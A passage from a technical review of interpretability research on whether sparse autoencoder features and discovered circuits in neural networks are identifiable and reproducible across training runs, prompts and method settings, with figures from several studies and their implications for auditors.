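Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability by comparing runs. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering $\Pi$, which may also flip signs, satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^\top\rVert \le \varepsilon_D$$

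for almost every activation $x$. This is easier to test than recovery of the true features, but it is weaker than the identifiability that Rothenberg defined. The minimum-norm solver passes it with no error at all, despite returning the wrong weights. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding true features, and it can't be more than that.

They also prove that even with a fixed dictionary, the codes may not be unique. Their proof puts four atoms in one plane, so that two different pairs can each be combined to give any vector in that plane. An encoder can switch from one pair to the other without changing the reconstruction. The theorem shows only that such a dictionary exists, not how often training produces one.

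Checking the restricted isometry property for every possible combination of latents is hopeless. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that the SAE uses: take the latents active on one input, add those active on another, and check this combined set $S$. They measure how far the set is from ideal with the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $D_S^\top D_S$:

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

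For two atoms with cosine similarity $c$, the eigenvalues are $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so $R = c^2$. $R$ is 0 for the perpendicular atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and 0.5 for $a_1$ and $a_3$.

If two SAEs meet this approximate condition and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, their dictionaries and codes converge as the reconstruction error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, the researchers worked through the proof in Lean, a proof checker, and found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof.

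They then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative coefficients, so the dictionary no longer needs separate atoms for opposite directions. Second, they added $R$ to the training loss. Third, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five iterations. The table shows results for the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. Code overlap is the Jaccard index of the latents that two matched SAEs activate on the same input, and dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms.

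| SAE | Pythia: error | Code overlap | Dictionary similarity | DINOv2: error | Code overlap | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| Also with $R$ in the loss | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

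On Pythia, most of the improvement came from allowing negative coefficients, and adding $R$ to the loss reversed part of that improvement. The full version had the lowest error on both models but was less stable than the plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. On synthetic data with random atoms, the full version had a code overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the plain TopK SAE. However, the synthetic coefficients could be negative, which put the plain TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

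In the TopK result on Pythia, dictionary similarity was 0.813, but code overlap was only 0.398, which means that two runs agreed on about 23 of the 40 active latents. This matters most to someone who reads an SAE's output. An auditor who asks which features were active on a particular text would often get a different list from another seed.

### How many latents reappear with another seed

Paulo and Belrose got their figure of 42 per cent by comparing two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30 per cent were shared.

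A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even $a_1$ and $a_3$ would count as a match in direction. In hundreds of dimensions, though, two random vectors rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so a match at 0.7 is unlikely to be chance. The similarities also fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less.

Training more SAEs slowly reduced the number of unmatched latents. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. This share seemed to level off above zero, so training more SAEs might never produce a complete list of latents.

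Many of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model predicted where it was active from that description with a score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short pieces of longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent. SAEs trained on random transformers also produce latents with good descriptions.

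Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a much larger experiment. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. The data and their order were the same in every run. For each latent in one SAE, with decoder vector $e_i$, they calculated how often a similar latent appeared in the other 95:

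$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\,\#\Big\{\text{runs } s : \max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The researchers call these groups stable and unstable.

### Why one study finds 42 per cent and the other 75

The two figures measure the same kind of thing, because averaging $\hat p_i$ over all latents gives the average share of an SAE's latents that another run contains. The experiments behind them differ in several ways:

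| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Condition for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Any latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |

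The larger dictionary probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they increased the number of latents. Pairing latents one to one explains little of it, because both teams also tried simply taking the nearest latent and got nearly the same results. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well could lower the figure considerably. Paulo and Belrose also trained for longer, which increases overlap and so would narrow the gap. Neither study varied these factors one at a time between the two setups, so we can't say how much each contributed.

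In both studies, overlap fell when more latents were active at once. We would expect this, because the uniqueness conditions become harder to meet as $k$ grows. Longer training helped in both, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Both also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. These are the results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with about 60 active latents. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality.

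| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$ at once. The most stable type here also has the worst reconstruction.

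### Unstable latents and the subspace they share

Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the network. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

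This is reassuring for someone describing the network's typical behaviour, but less so for an auditor looking for something rare. A latent that is active on only a handful of texts can hardly affect the average prediction error, even if it is decisive on those texts.

Although unstable latents didn't reappear individually, together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents and used them to approximate the unstable latents of a second SAE. The approximation was nearly as good as one using the second SAE's own main directions. This suggests the runs found the same subspace but divided it up differently.

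A simulation shows how that can happen. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many features in a plane, different sets of directions can account for the data almost equally well, as in the example with three atoms, so the plane is much easier to recover than the features in it.

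Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768. Random subspaces of that size would also overlap a lot, so the evidence is how closely the approximations match. Even if the subspace is perfectly reproducible, an auditor learns little about what the network represents from knowing that something lies in it.

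### The case that consistency is achievable

Song and colleagues think researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency between runs and should report it as a standard measure of an SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and got an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents from different runs. TopK and a close relative were the most consistent of several SAE types compared.

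The figure of 0.80 is the average similarity between paired latents, not the proportion of latents that were shared. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, or if three quarters were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.20. The result is still better than Paulo and Belrose's, because 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so the figure is closer to what is achievable than to what an ordinary run produces.

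Song and colleagues' result for TopK SAEs contradicts the finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that the number of dead latents, which never become active, may explain part of the disagreement. This is plausible because many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were rarely active, and these matched poorly. Among their TopK latents, the average similarity was 0.51 for the least frequently active and 0.96 for the most frequently active.

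Their simulations also show that two runs can disagree without either being wrong. An SAE with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, each run can represent the same feature in several slightly different ways. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60 because the SAE had to leave most features out.

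### Archetypal SAEs and pooled dictionaries

Other researchers have tried to build consistency into the SAE. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, so that it can't point in a direction far from the data. They summarise the activations as a table $C$ of 32,000 cluster centres and train a table of weights $W$, along with a small correction $\Lambda$:

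$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are nonnegative and sum to one. On DINOv2, dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Reconstruction quality was almost the same.

Brzozowski and Chung traced this stability to the starting point. Every run begins with the same dictionary, because $C$ is fixed across runs and $W$ starts as the identity matrix. As with the shared seed in Gemma Scope, the final dictionaries could match because training hadn't moved them far. To test this, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched atoms in two runs, so lower numbers mean more similar dictionaries.

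| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable on both models. In another experiment on Pythia, each archetypal SAE had a random start too. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. Restricting the atoms therefore slowed convergence rather than causing it. The tests covered only one class of images and one layer of one language model, with a single group of settings, but they show that the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its starting point.

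Brzozowski and Chung suggest plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If it starts high and falls, the data are making the runs converge. If it starts at zero, the plot can't show whether they would have converged from different starting points. They also warn that cosine similarity can be misleading when activations have a large common offset. Pythia's cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 with each other before the researchers subtracted the mean activation, and almost exactly zero afterwards.

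This criticism doesn't apply to some of the archetypal SAE's other results. Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were about 94 to 96 per cent accurate, compared with 80 to 83 per cent for most other SAEs. This test measures recovery of known concepts directly, so the scores don't depend on agreement between runs.

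Gerasimov and colleagues pool the atoms from several SAEs instead of restricting the training runs. They remove near-duplicates and keep the 16,384 atoms that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructs activations almost as well as an ordinary one. It is stable partly because the researchers chose atoms that reappear. The further training made some atoms less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. An auditor could use a pooled dictionary to get a list of features that depends less on one seed, but the selection would tend to discard rare ones.

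### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the analyst has to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction adds missing information, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a guide. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents.

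Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. In the earlier plane example, if $a_1$ stands for blue and $a_2$ for square, then $a_3$ stands for blue square. The sparsity penalty is 2 when (1, 1) is written as $a_1 + a_2$, and 1.41 when it is written as $\sqrt 2\, a_3$.

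To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the atoms, and a sparse method will look for parts in any collection of vectors. The experiment shows that many latents can be decomposed, but not that the network uses the parts.

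Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true list of features exists. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed dictionary of $M$, that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the isometry condition, and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation with fewer active features. Any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active features for some activations.

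Real SAEs are smaller than $M$ and make errors, so a second theorem covers that case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active, with features in order from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents and close to the lowest possible error recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

for some constant $C$. The theorem requires a suitable number of active latents and, among other things, that no feature always appears with another. As SAEs grow, they should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

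Peng and colleagues tested whether different SAEs learn the same features, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for search. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, the shared proportion was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

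These results are consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that small SAEs lack some of the latents in larger ones. An SAE with 1,536 latents must have at least 768 without a one-to-one partner in an SAE half its size, even if it keeps everything the smaller one found. The disagreement is about combined features, such as the one for Einstein, which Peng and colleagues expect to separate again in large enough SAEs.

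The theory doesn't predict how many features should persist, because $C$ is unknown. If $p_i$ fell in proportion to $1/i^2$ and $C$ were 1, the theorem would guarantee about 64 features in an SAE with 4,096 latents, while the experiment found about 2,900 persistent directions. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also found better recovery than the theorem guarantees. The theory does predict persistence itself, but other explanations could predict it too, such as a tendency for SAEs of every size to find the most common patterns first.

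The theory's most unusual prediction is that broad features lost in medium-sized SAEs should return in larger ones. For one model, Peng and colleagues looked for a latent that responds to words beginning with "a". Small SAEs had one, medium-sized SAEs split it into latents for "ab", "ap" and other beginnings, and the largest SAEs had both the broad latent and the narrow ones. But the researchers had allowed more latents to be active at once in the larger SAEs. When they allowed the same number in the smaller ones, the broad latent no longer disappeared at medium sizes. So whether an SAE has a "begins with a" feature can depend on how many latents the analyst lets it use at once.

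## Circuit discovery: whether the circuit is unique

A computer can test every possible circuit in a very small network, which shows directly whether the best one is unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks that compute simple logical functions. An SAE has too many possible dictionaries to test them all, so researchers compare the few that training produces.

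### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which makes 18 connections. A circuit is any subset of the neurons and connections that contains a path from the inputs to the output. The researchers ran each circuit as a network in its own right, with everything else deleted, and calculated its error over the set of test inputs $X$:

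$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x) = f(x)\big]$$

Here $C(x)$ is the circuit's answer, $f(x)$ is the full network's answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. A perfect circuit has an error of zero, and this network had 85 such circuits.

An explanation should also describe what each neuron in the circuit does. In this study, an interpretation assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or NOR. The interpretation is consistent if, for every neuron, a cut-off divides the activations into 0s and 1s, and the gate always gives the right value from the values of the neurons before it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 altogether.

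The researchers list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which shows where such numbers come from. One neuron in it has three levels of activation, so there are two places to cut:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut at −0.003 | Cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cutoff, the neuron is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. With the higher cutoff, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both readings fit the neuron's behavior on every input.

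Other interpretations on the list differ only in situations that never arise. Suppose a later neuron reads a NAND and a NOR. It never receives 0 from the NAND and 1 from the NOR, because whenever the NOR gives 1, so does the NAND. An OR gate and a gate that copies the NAND disagree only on that combination, so both fit. If we count two interpretations as different only when they give some neuron a different value on an actual input, the 24 shrink to six. Patching could also separate some of the others, by copying one neuron's activation from a different input to create the missing combination. The total of 45,500 therefore probably overstates the number of different explanations, but even six is too many to say what the circuit computes.

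### Testing an algorithm against the network

A researcher can also work in the opposite direction, by proposing an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. For example, XOR is the same as P AND Q, where P is "A OR B" and Q is "NOT (A AND B)". With inputs (1, 1), Q is 0, so the output is 0. With inputs (0, 1), Q is 1. If we run the algorithm on (1, 1) but replace Q with its value from (0, 1), the output becomes 1. If a neuron carries Q, then copying its activation from the (0, 1) run into the (1, 1) run should also make the network output 1.

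Méloux and colleagues score this causal alignment by the share of all pairs of inputs for which the algorithm and the network agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_{Q \leftarrow Q(s)}(b) = f_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b)\big]$$

The network runs on input $b$, input $s$ supplies the replacement value, and $h$ is the activation that supposedly carries Q. With two binary inputs, there are 16 pairs $(b, s)$. A mapping specifies which neurons carry each intermediate value and which activations count as 0 and 1. A mapping is perfect if its score is 1 for every intermediate value.

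The researchers tried only two algorithms on the network with 85 circuits, and both had perfect mappings. They found 159 such mappings in total, even after excluding any contained in a larger one. So this stricter, causal test could not identify which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

Of all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, four had perfect mappings in the second XOR network. Two of the four describe the same neurons with their 0s and 1s exchanged, so they hardly differ as accounts of the mechanism. But in both formulas, either of two neurons could carry "A OR B", so its location would be ambiguous even if we treated the two formulas as one.

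### Larger networks and more tasks

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping.

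By contrast, the number of explanations fell significantly as the researchers trained networks with three neurons per layer on more logic gates at once, from one to four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. They found no further significant change beyond four gates.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and one output. They could not list all of its circuits, so they cut the network at the first three-neuron layer and searched only the part after the cut. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. Joining the complete earlier part to any of these gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

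Circuits that keep the complete earlier part share its 117,120 connections and can differ only in the last 21, so any two of them have a Jaccard index above 0.999. A count of valid circuits doesn't show how different they are, so an auditor should also ask for the overlap.

Choosing the sparsest circuit does not always yield a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra neuron should rule out an entirely different explanation, and report that sparsity did not single one out in their experiments. Two circuits can tie for smallest, as in the network with two equal parallel paths. Even a unique smallest circuit can have several interpretations. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest of the 59 perfect circuits in its network.

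These are toy networks, and the ambiguity might disappear in language models, which are transformers trained on vast and varied text. The researchers accept that it might, but reply that anyone who believes so has to show why. Their own results don't predict whether it would, because a language model is far larger than these networks, which should increase the number of explanations, but also performs far more tasks, which should reduce it.

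A stricter test might also leave fewer candidates. Deleting everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the deleted parts did nothing in the full network. The researchers suggest borrowing from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

### How a program finds a circuit in a language model

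Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers run a discovery program many times under slightly different conditions and compare the results. This measures how stable the results are, but too little data can make them unstable even when only one circuit exists.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a popular refinement of edge attribution patching. The program works in four steps:

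1. Take a clean prompt and a corrupted one, as in activation patching.
2. Estimate from gradients what patching each edge would do to the metric.
3. Combine each edge's scores across all the prompts, usually by adding or averaging them.
4. Keep the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

For step 2, EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_e$ and $\tilde a_e$ are the edge's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric at step $k$, the score is

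$$(a_e - \tilde a_e)\cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Some of the variation comes from the network rather than from this approximation. The researchers measured the exact effect of removing each edge of GPT-2 small and found that it differed considerably from prompt to prompt. The gradient estimates varied even more relative to their average.

The cut-off in step 4 turns small differences in scores into different circuits. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.11 and 0.10, each varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and only one of them can stay in the circuit. With 100 prompts, the program keeps the weaker edge about 36 per cent of the time. This kind of instability disappears with more data, and with 10,000 prompts the program almost never keeps the weaker edge.

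### New samples, paraphrases and settings

The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of the more recent Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the task from the opening example, the model has to name the person who receives the bag. In Greater-Than, it has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. In subject-verb agreement, it has to choose a singular or plural verb.

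The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. They bootstrapped them, drawing a new set of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out. They also generated new prompts from the same templates and paraphrased the original ones.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
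| New sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, circuits changed more when the same prompts were redrawn than when they were reworded, and part of this gap comes from how the averages were calculated. The paraphrase average covers five combinations of model and task and leaves out subject-verb agreement. The bootstrap average for those five is even lower, at 0.43. The prompts also seem to differ between tests. For IOI in the base Llama model, the average circuit error was 0.66 in the bootstrap test, but 0.15 with new sets and 0.16 with paraphrases. The study used both a published dataset and a prompt generator, which could explain this difference. The table therefore doesn't show that rewording prompts changes a circuit less than drawing a new sample.

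An error of 0.66 also means that the circuit disagreed with the full model on two thirds of the prompts. If circuits this inaccurate change from run to run, the program is unreliable on this task, but the model doesn't necessarily have several good explanations.

Changing the program's settings had some of the largest effects. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, with a Jaccard index of 0.086. That means they had three edges in common:

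$$\frac{3}{28 + 10 - 3} = 0.086$$

The two configurations differ in how they combine an edge's scores across prompts and in what they replace activations with. The 28-edge circuit comes from summing the scores and using average activations. The 10-edge circuit comes from taking the median score and using activations from corrupted prompts. A third configuration, with sums and corrupted prompts, separates the two changes. Its circuit has 16 edges and an index of 0.571 with the 28-edge circuit. That equals 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges. They can therefore include at most three of the 10-edge circuit's edges, for an index of no more than 0.13. Switching from the sum to the median alone thus replaced at least 13 of the 16 edges.

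The sum measures an edge's total effect across prompts, while the median measures its effect on a typical prompt. An edge with a very large effect on only a few prompts has a large sum but a median near zero, so the two settings can both produce accurate lists of edges even though only the first list includes that edge.

All three circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but this may not mean that they are equally good explanations. Five configurations that used corrupted prompts gave circuits of 10 to 23 edges, and all five had the same error and the same divergence from the model's probabilities, to two digits. Perhaps circuits this small hardly change the output of the corrupted run, in which case the test would give almost any small circuit the same score. An auditor could check this by scoring an empty circuit.

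The runs did consistently exclude most edges. When the researchers varied several settings at once on GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 of those appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits.

### What the Jaccard index means for a very small circuit

If two circuits have $n$ edges each and differ in $m$ of them, their Jaccard index is

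$$J = \frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.56 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the edges differ. That is 56 edges in a circuit of 200, but two in a circuit of seven, and those two may both have been close to the cut-off. Circuits of different sizes can't reach 1. The circuits with 10 and 28 edges could not have scored above 0.36 even if one had contained the other.

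Many circuits in this study were tiny because of its stopping rule. The program started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until the edges formed a path from input to output. It stopped there even if the circuit didn't reproduce the model's behaviour. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings.

Small circuits can also make a method look too stable. GPT-2 small had an index of 1.00 on subject-verb agreement in the bootstrap test, but nearly every configuration reported for that task found a circuit with a single edge, and comparing two one-edge circuits can only give 0 or 1. The one exception found 21 edges, which did not include the edge the others found. Excluding GPT-2 small's score on this task lowers the bootstrap average from about 0.56 to 0.50.

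So the low figures exaggerate how much of the network is in dispute, but they are still informative. Two random selections of 10 and 28 edges would almost certainly share none, so an overlap of three is far more than chance would produce, though still far too small for a company to file either list as the edges responsible.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error across bootstrap samples. To interpret these figures, an auditor would need the circuit's size and average error. The error matters because circuits can become more stable while becoming less accurate, as happened when the researchers added large random disturbances to GPT-2's token vectors.

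### A more stable estimator

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula. It multiplies an edge's total change by the average gradient, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\big(a_e^{k+1} - a_e^{k}\big)$$

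The counterexample to EAP-IG has two edges whose effects on the output add up. Over three steps, the first edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 2/3, the sum of each rise multiplied by its gradient. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The second edge's activation rises by 1 at every step with a gradient of 1/3, so EAP-IG and CEAP both correctly score it as 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher even though the second has the larger effect. CEAP scores the first edge as 0.67 and ranks the two correctly.

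Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this ranking right when the output is a sum of separate contributions. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers combine its parts in nonlinear ways, so the proof is only a guide to what happens in a real model. The proof also doesn't cover variance.

They therefore tested variance directly by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. They did this for two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, with a separate comparison for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they weren't consistently more faithful. The new estimator therefore makes a circuit easier to reproduce without clearly making it a better description of the model.

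### Different circuits for different templates

If a model uses different circuits for different prompts, no estimator can make those circuits agree. To test for this, Wu and colleagues ran circuit discovery separately on each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in a small Pythia model.

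One comparison used a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the fragment "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the fragment, the full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the incorrect ones. The fragment's own circuit gave the correct forms 7 points more, while the other prompt's circuit gave them 22 points less.

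This finding is hard to square with the average index of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that paraphrasing can produce "dramatically different circuits", but paraphrased prompts had the highest average overlap in that study. The two experiments compared different things:

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit describes | A whole set of prompts | One prompt |
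| Typical size | Often a few dozen edges or fewer | Hundreds to thousands of edges |
| Subject-verb agreement | Not in the paraphrase test | The clearest example |

Both results can be true. All templates might share the few strongest edges and differ in hundreds of weaker ones. Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts in every set use path A and the other half use path B. Both paths will then have high average scores in every set, so the circuit looks stable although no single prompt uses all of it. An auditor who sees a stable circuit for a mixed set of prompts should ask for a separate circuit for each template.

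Wu and colleagues conclude, more boldly, that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. Whether it is attainable depends on how many distinct circuits the templates use. The templates in their main example fell into two groups, and if new templates kept falling into the same groups, a short list of circuits might be enough. The finding also differs from the ambiguity in the XOR network, where many circuits explained the same behaviour on the same inputs. Here, only one circuit might explain the behaviour on each template, and the mistake would be to treat "subject-verb agreement" as one behaviour.

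They also checked whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero and which other researchers had trained to be easier to interpret, use one circuit for all templates. On two Python coding tasks, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 and 0.39 in a sparse model, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 in an ordinary model with similar performance. Making the models sparser increased the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the sparser models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

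### Why faithfulness varies between prompts

A circuit can be faithful on average and look terrible on individual prompts. Let $Q$ be how much the full model's metric changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and let $Q_C$ be the change when only the circuit responds. Then

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q}\right|$$

A perfect unfaithfulness score is 0. For one subject-verb prompt, Wu and colleagues measured 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger one. They consider such extreme scores largely benign because the scores come from dividing by a very small $Q$. If $Q$ is 0.50 and the circuit gives 0.45, the gap is 0.05 and the unfaithfulness is 0.1. If $Q$ is 0.005 and the circuit gives 0.055, the gap is still 0.05 but the unfaithfulness is 10. In their data, prompts with a small $Q$ tended to have worse scores but smaller gaps.

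A second reason for the pattern is that when the total effect is large, most of the increase comes from the edges that were already the most important. When the total effect is small, it is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

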